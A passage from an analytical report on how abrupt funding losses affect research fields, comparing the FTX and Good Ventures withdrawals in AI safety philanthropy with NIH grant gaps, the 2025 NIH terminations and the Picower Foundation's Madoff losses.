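Small numbers would also limit this method. A field of 300 technical researchers growing at 28% a year adds about seven a month, or 21 in three months. Random variation could easily move that total by four or five, so a three-month drop in hiring across the field would have to exceed 40% to stand out clearly. Records of when each grant began and ended would help, because researchers could look for gaps in the work of people who lost funding.

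## How other sudden funding losses compare

In other sciences, a funding gap of a month or more has driven young researchers out of their jobs for years, even when the money eventually arrived. Teams with a second major grant showed no such effect. We can't establish this effect from the FTX case alone, because many grantees soon found other money and nobody tracked the rest. AI safety also had a more recent funding loss, when its largest donor withdrew.

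### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. In 2024 it decided to stop funding several areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It did not publish a list, but grantees and commenters identified the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, research on whether AI systems could have moral status ("digital minds"), and the community around LessWrong and Lightcone.

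Open Philanthropy recommended about $650 million in grants in 2022, and 5% of that is about $33 million. So the withdrawals could have been as large as the Future Fund's estimated AI safety awards, although some of the money had funded work on animals.

FTX's failure ended funding for all its grantees, whatever they worked on, while Good Ventures chose which groups to drop. Moskovitz explained that each area took up his energy and attention and used political influence as well as money. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, which centres on LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). This is still a judgement about the recipients, though not the usual one that a project has failed, and other donors might share it. The withdrawals are therefore a less clean natural experiment than the FTX collapse.

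Good Ventures told the affected grantees about its withdrawal before the public announcement, so they had more warning than FTX's grantees. But they had fewer other funders to turn to, because Open Philanthropy, which had run the largest rescue programme in 2022, relied on Good Ventures as its own main donor. Open Philanthropy offered no comparable emergency fund this time and invited other donors to take over the funding.

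One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round estimated that AI safety groups in the excluded areas had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. The round's funding bar for these groups was 1.5 to 3 times as high as the bar for other applicants. The fund gave more than $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but the adviser still saw many gaps.

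Lightcone had begun to lose this money before the announcement. According to Habryka, in about 2023, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy decided to fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. He said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built so that donors besides Jaan Tallinn could fund small projects. The cut therefore also affected applicants who had never received Good Ventures money.

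LessWrong stayed online after losing two major funders, neither of which replaced the other. That is better evidence of resilience than if it had survived the FTX collapse with Open Philanthropy's help. But Lightcone made deep cuts, and we can't separate how much each funding loss and the FTX estate's lawsuit affected its budget.

A funder that still exists can also reverse its decisions. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again, and to considering more right-of-centre AI policy work. Renewed funding would not necessarily bring back researchers who had left in the meantime.

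### How concentrated AI safety funding is now

The FTX collapse made AI safety more dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy provided 62% of the four main funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Without the Future Fund, its share would have been 86%. The adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures still provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that it often provided about 80% of the budget of an organisation it supported. The 2022 and 2024 figures cover different donors, so they don't show that funding has become less concentrated.

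*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 and found that $34 million, or 86% of the total, went to AI. This is nearly five times SFF's estimated AI safety giving in 2022, and slightly more than the Future Fund's. The analysis classified whole organisations from their websites, so some of the money may have paid for other work.

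Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, compares current funders, but many of its figures are best guesses from public information. Some money also appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds BlueDot, a training organisation that also makes grants. A longer list of funders therefore doesn't always mean more independent sources of money. The forum version uses Coefficient Giving's public grants but lacks a total for its non-public ones, so any exact percentage for 2026 would be misleading.

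Shareholders in AI companies could become major new donors. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quoted Alexander Berger as saying that if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the new donors gave away 10% of their assets each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes. One percent of that would be $400 million, more than 12 times what the Future Fund awarded for AI safety.

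Anthropic went public in November 2026, but this has not yet produced $40 billion in grants. Shareholders may give more slowly than expected, their pledges may not be legally binding, and most of the money could go to other causes. Organisations that hire staff because they expect these gifts would take the same kind of risk as those that planned around the Future Fund's growth.

The new money could also be poorly diversified despite coming from many donors. All of FTX's main donors worked at FTX or Alameda, and many of the new donors will hold shares in one or two AI companies. If those shares fell sharply, many donors could cut back at the same time. Some grantees would also be testing or criticising the company that made their donors rich.

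Coefficient Giving is trying to attract more donors. It has set up separate funds for AI safety and other areas, which outside donors can join, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes. This protects grantees if Good Ventures leaves again, but it helps less if Coefficient Giving's staff think a project isn't worth funding. Companies are becoming donors too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits.

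### Gaps in American medical research grants

Medical research offers a cleaner test of what happens when money stops than anything in AI safety. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of American medical research. Its main grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory must apply to renew it. Even when the application succeeds, the new money may come late, for instance because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

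*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used these delays as a natural experiment. It looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, and compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days with laboratories that didn't. About a fifth of the grants had such a gap, with a median length of 88 days. The study used university payroll and tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01, and another 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories that had several.

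In the single-grant laboratories, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. The effect appeared immediately and lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while professors showed no effect. About half of the additional people without US jobs seem to have left the country, and most of the group published less.

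In laboratories with several R01 grants, a funding gap had no measurable effect on jobs or earnings. The heads of these laboratories could pay salaries from another grant while they waited. The difference between the two groups also makes it more likely that the gap itself caused the harm in other laboratories, because a general decline in research careers would probably have affected both.

Late applications could still differ in quality. Each resubmission made a funding gap 12 percentage points more likely. But the main results held when Tham and colleagues compared laboratories with the same number of resubmissions.

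Some laboratories in the study lost staff even though all of them eventually got their money. One laboratory head reported that a technician had taken another job by the time the grant was renewed. Similarly, an FTX grantee who received a replacement grant in early 2023 may have lost staff in the meantime, even though a funding database would show the project as rescued.

In the study, funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that the first weeks matter most. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer FTX grantees within six weeks, which was fast for a large funder but longer than the study's 30-day threshold for an interruption.

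An effect this small would not show up in counts of AI safety researchers. If 100 of the field's roughly 300 technical researchers had had a similar funding gap in 2022 and reacted the same way, about three more than usual would have left.

### Federal cuts to narrow fields

The NIH eventually provided the funding it had delayed. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied larger losses that other funders could partly replace. It identified narrow fields, such as cardiovascular research, where total federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40%, and compared researchers already working in those fields with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The data covered about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017.

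| Outcome | Change after a cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |
| Chance of being named on a patent | Roughly doubled |

The effects appeared only among researchers who had not won a grant recently and so probably needed a new one. The effect on FTX's grantees would likewise have depended on how much of their money had already arrived.

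Publications fell by about as much as total funding. This gives some support to the crude assumption that AI safety papers would fall in proportion to lost funding. However, the kind of funding also changed, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

Private money replaced part of the lost funding, but the research changed. The drop in publications tended to be in more basic and more highly cited papers, and the additional patents tended to be of lower quality. When a company owned a patent, the same company had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% Babina and colleagues would have expected by chance.

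AI safety could change in a similar way if companies replaced philanthropists as its funders. A researcher who lost a grant and joined an AI company might keep studying the same problem, but the company could decide what to publish and which of its products to test.

### The mass terminations of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of active research grants. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, counted 2,291 grants that the NIH ended between February and August, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Recipients had already spent about 52% of the money awarded. Combining the number of grants with the share of money cancelled gives these approximate figures:

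| Position | Grants ended | Money withdrawn | Average per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,044 | $1.7 billion | $1.6 million |
| Associate professor | 366 | $300 million | $820,000 |
| Assistant professor | 251 | $94 million | $370,000 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 100 | $7.4 million | $74,000 |
| Doctoral student | 279 | $6.4 million | $23,000 |
| Others | 251 | $330 million | $1.3 million |

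Postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students held about a sixth of the cancelled grants but lost only about $14 million, or 0.6% of the money. As with the Future Fund's grants to individuals, replacing these grants would have taken little money but a lot of staff time.

Oliveira and colleagues did not measure what happened to these researchers afterwards. The terminations are also a poor natural experiment because the government targeted particular subjects and universities. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) reported on a survey of 941 scientists who had lost grants. Researchers from ethnic minorities were nearly three times as likely as white men to have lost a grant for a reason related to equity. A simple comparison of cancelled and surviving grants would therefore mix the effect of losing funding with differences between the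 subjects and the researchers.

Restoring a grant does not necessarily undo the harm of losing it. The Wall Street Journal (2026) cited estimates by Grant Witness, a watchdog, that the government had terminated, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025. Court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them, or 78%, but universities had already laid off staff and cancelled projects.

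Researchers gave less encouraging answers in a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports that 35% had recovered all their funding after the first cuts, 26% had recovered some and 27% none. The figures are for the end of 2025, months before the Grant Witness estimate, and people with serious losses may have been keener to answer. Partnership to End Addiction reported that more than a quarter of respondents had laid off lab members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research.

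Losing a team can do more harm than losing the same amount of money from an equipment or travel budget. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes a 60-year-old Harvard laboratory head who had lost his staff. He estimated that the loss had set him back a decade, and thought someone at his career stage probably couldn't recover.

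The pressure also seems to have changed research that had lost no money. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied 28,081 economics papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They tracked words that US agencies reportedly began flagging in early 2025, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", and compared universities that relied heavily on federal research funding with those that relied on it less.

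The share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. The decline was similar among papers that acknowledged no federal funding. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of these topics, so economists changed their topics as well as their wording. The more dependent universities did not produce noticeably fewer papers than the others. One version of the analysis, which classified each author by their own university alone, found a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

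A private donor has much less power than a government, but a field that depends on one donor could react similarly. Moskovitz acknowledged in 2024 that his decisions had a chilling effect, which he said he hadn't intended. If researchers avoid topics they think a donor dislikes, the number of papers might not change.

### The Picower Foundation

The closest match to FTX is the Picower Foundation, which another fraud destroyed. The foundation gave nearly $300 million over about two decades, much of it for medical research, and kept almost all of its $1 billion in assets with Bernard Madoff. In December 2008, Madoff's investment firm was exposed as a Ponzi scheme. Within days, the foundation told grantees at Harvard Medical School that it had stopped all grantmaking. As with FTX, the grantees' research had nothing to do with the failure.

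Bruce Spiegelman, a cell biologist in Boston, lost two yearly payments of $300,000. But he had just received his payment for 2009, so his laboratory could run as usual for most of that year. Mirviss interviewed him that October for *Madoff Investor Found Dead In Pool* (2009), when the money was about to run out and he had found no replacement. Anyone who checked on him six months after the Madoff collapse would have seen no effect. Some FTX grantees with a year's money in the bank would have looked equally secure in mid-2023.

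The foundation had also given $50 million to create a brain research institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The institute's director called the foundation's closure a "huge setback", according to The Tech's *Madoff Collapse Wipes Out $2M Grant from Picower Foundation* (2009). The institute was still running five months later. The Tech's *MIT Picower Institute Suffers From Madoff Losses* (2009) reported that the director saw the time scientists now had to spend raising money as the main harm.

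The institute lost a programme for risky projects. The foundation had promised $4 million so that each of the institute's 11 laboratories could try ideas that other funders would normally reject, but only half of the money arrived. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Madoff scandal may impede Penn research* (2009) reported a similar pattern at the University of Pennsylvania, where federal grants supported much of the same research but the Picower money had paid for unusual experiments. The foundation's money was hard to replace for the riskiest work at both universities, even though the organisations themselves could easily replace it. An AI safety organisation that survived the loss of its FTX grant may likewise have dropped the project the grant was meant for.

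These cases don't fully isolate the effects of losing funding either, because other events happened around the same time. The MIT institute expected to win more federal grants in 2009 because of President Obama's economic stimulus, much as the release of ChatGPT brought new money to AI safety just after FTX failed.

The Picowers, unlike FTX's founders, still had a fortune. Jeffry Picower had withdrawn billions from Madoff's firm, and after his death his estate agreed to return $7.2 billion to the victims (The Forward's *Foundation Headed by Widow of Madoff’s Largest Beneficiary Grants $104 Million*). His widow used $3.6 billion of what remained to start a new foundation in 2012 (Freedom Together Foundation's *The Origins of JPB*). By 2023 it had given more than $250 million for medical research, some of it to the same MIT institute (Freedom Together Foundation's *The Core of the Foundation’s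 Work*). The Picowers' funding therefore resumed, but only after more than three years, longer than most junior researchers could wait.

### What carries over to AI safety

Of the lessons from other funding losses, the value of a second funder probably applies best to AI safety. It fits what happened after FTX failed. The Alignment Research Center had other supporters and carried on, while AI Safety Support ran out of money waiting for one decision. But a second funder helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first, and Open Philanthropy also lost much of its wealth in the year FTX collapsed.

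When medical laboratories lost funding, the harm fell mostly on junior staff, and professors were more protected. Founders of small AI safety nonprofits have less of that protection because the grant may pay them too, so losing it could harm them as well as their junior staff.

Small organisations have the advantage that their funders can move quickly. A new NIH grant typically arrives 8 to 20 months after the application deadline, while Nonlinear and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's volunteers could approve emergency money much faster. A fund that immediately paid one or two months' salary might prevent more departures than a larger grant later, although nobody has tested this in AI safety.

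Young AI safety researchers also have better-paid alternatives than most biologists. In the NIH study, people who lost funding but kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their colleagues afterwards, whereas a machine learning researcher who leaves a nonprofit may well earn more. This could make AI safety researchers quicker to leave, but some would join a company's safety team and continue similar work. Counting everyone who left a nonprofit would then overstate the loss to the field, and the loss couldn't be measured from their pay either.

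AI safety funders also know one another far better than the many agencies and foundations that pay for medical research do. This helped in 2022, when Open Philanthropy could ask the Future Fund's former staff about their grantees. But one funder's doubts, or even its silence, can also discourage others from giving, as happened to AI Safety Support when a donor misread the Long-Term Future Fund's delay.
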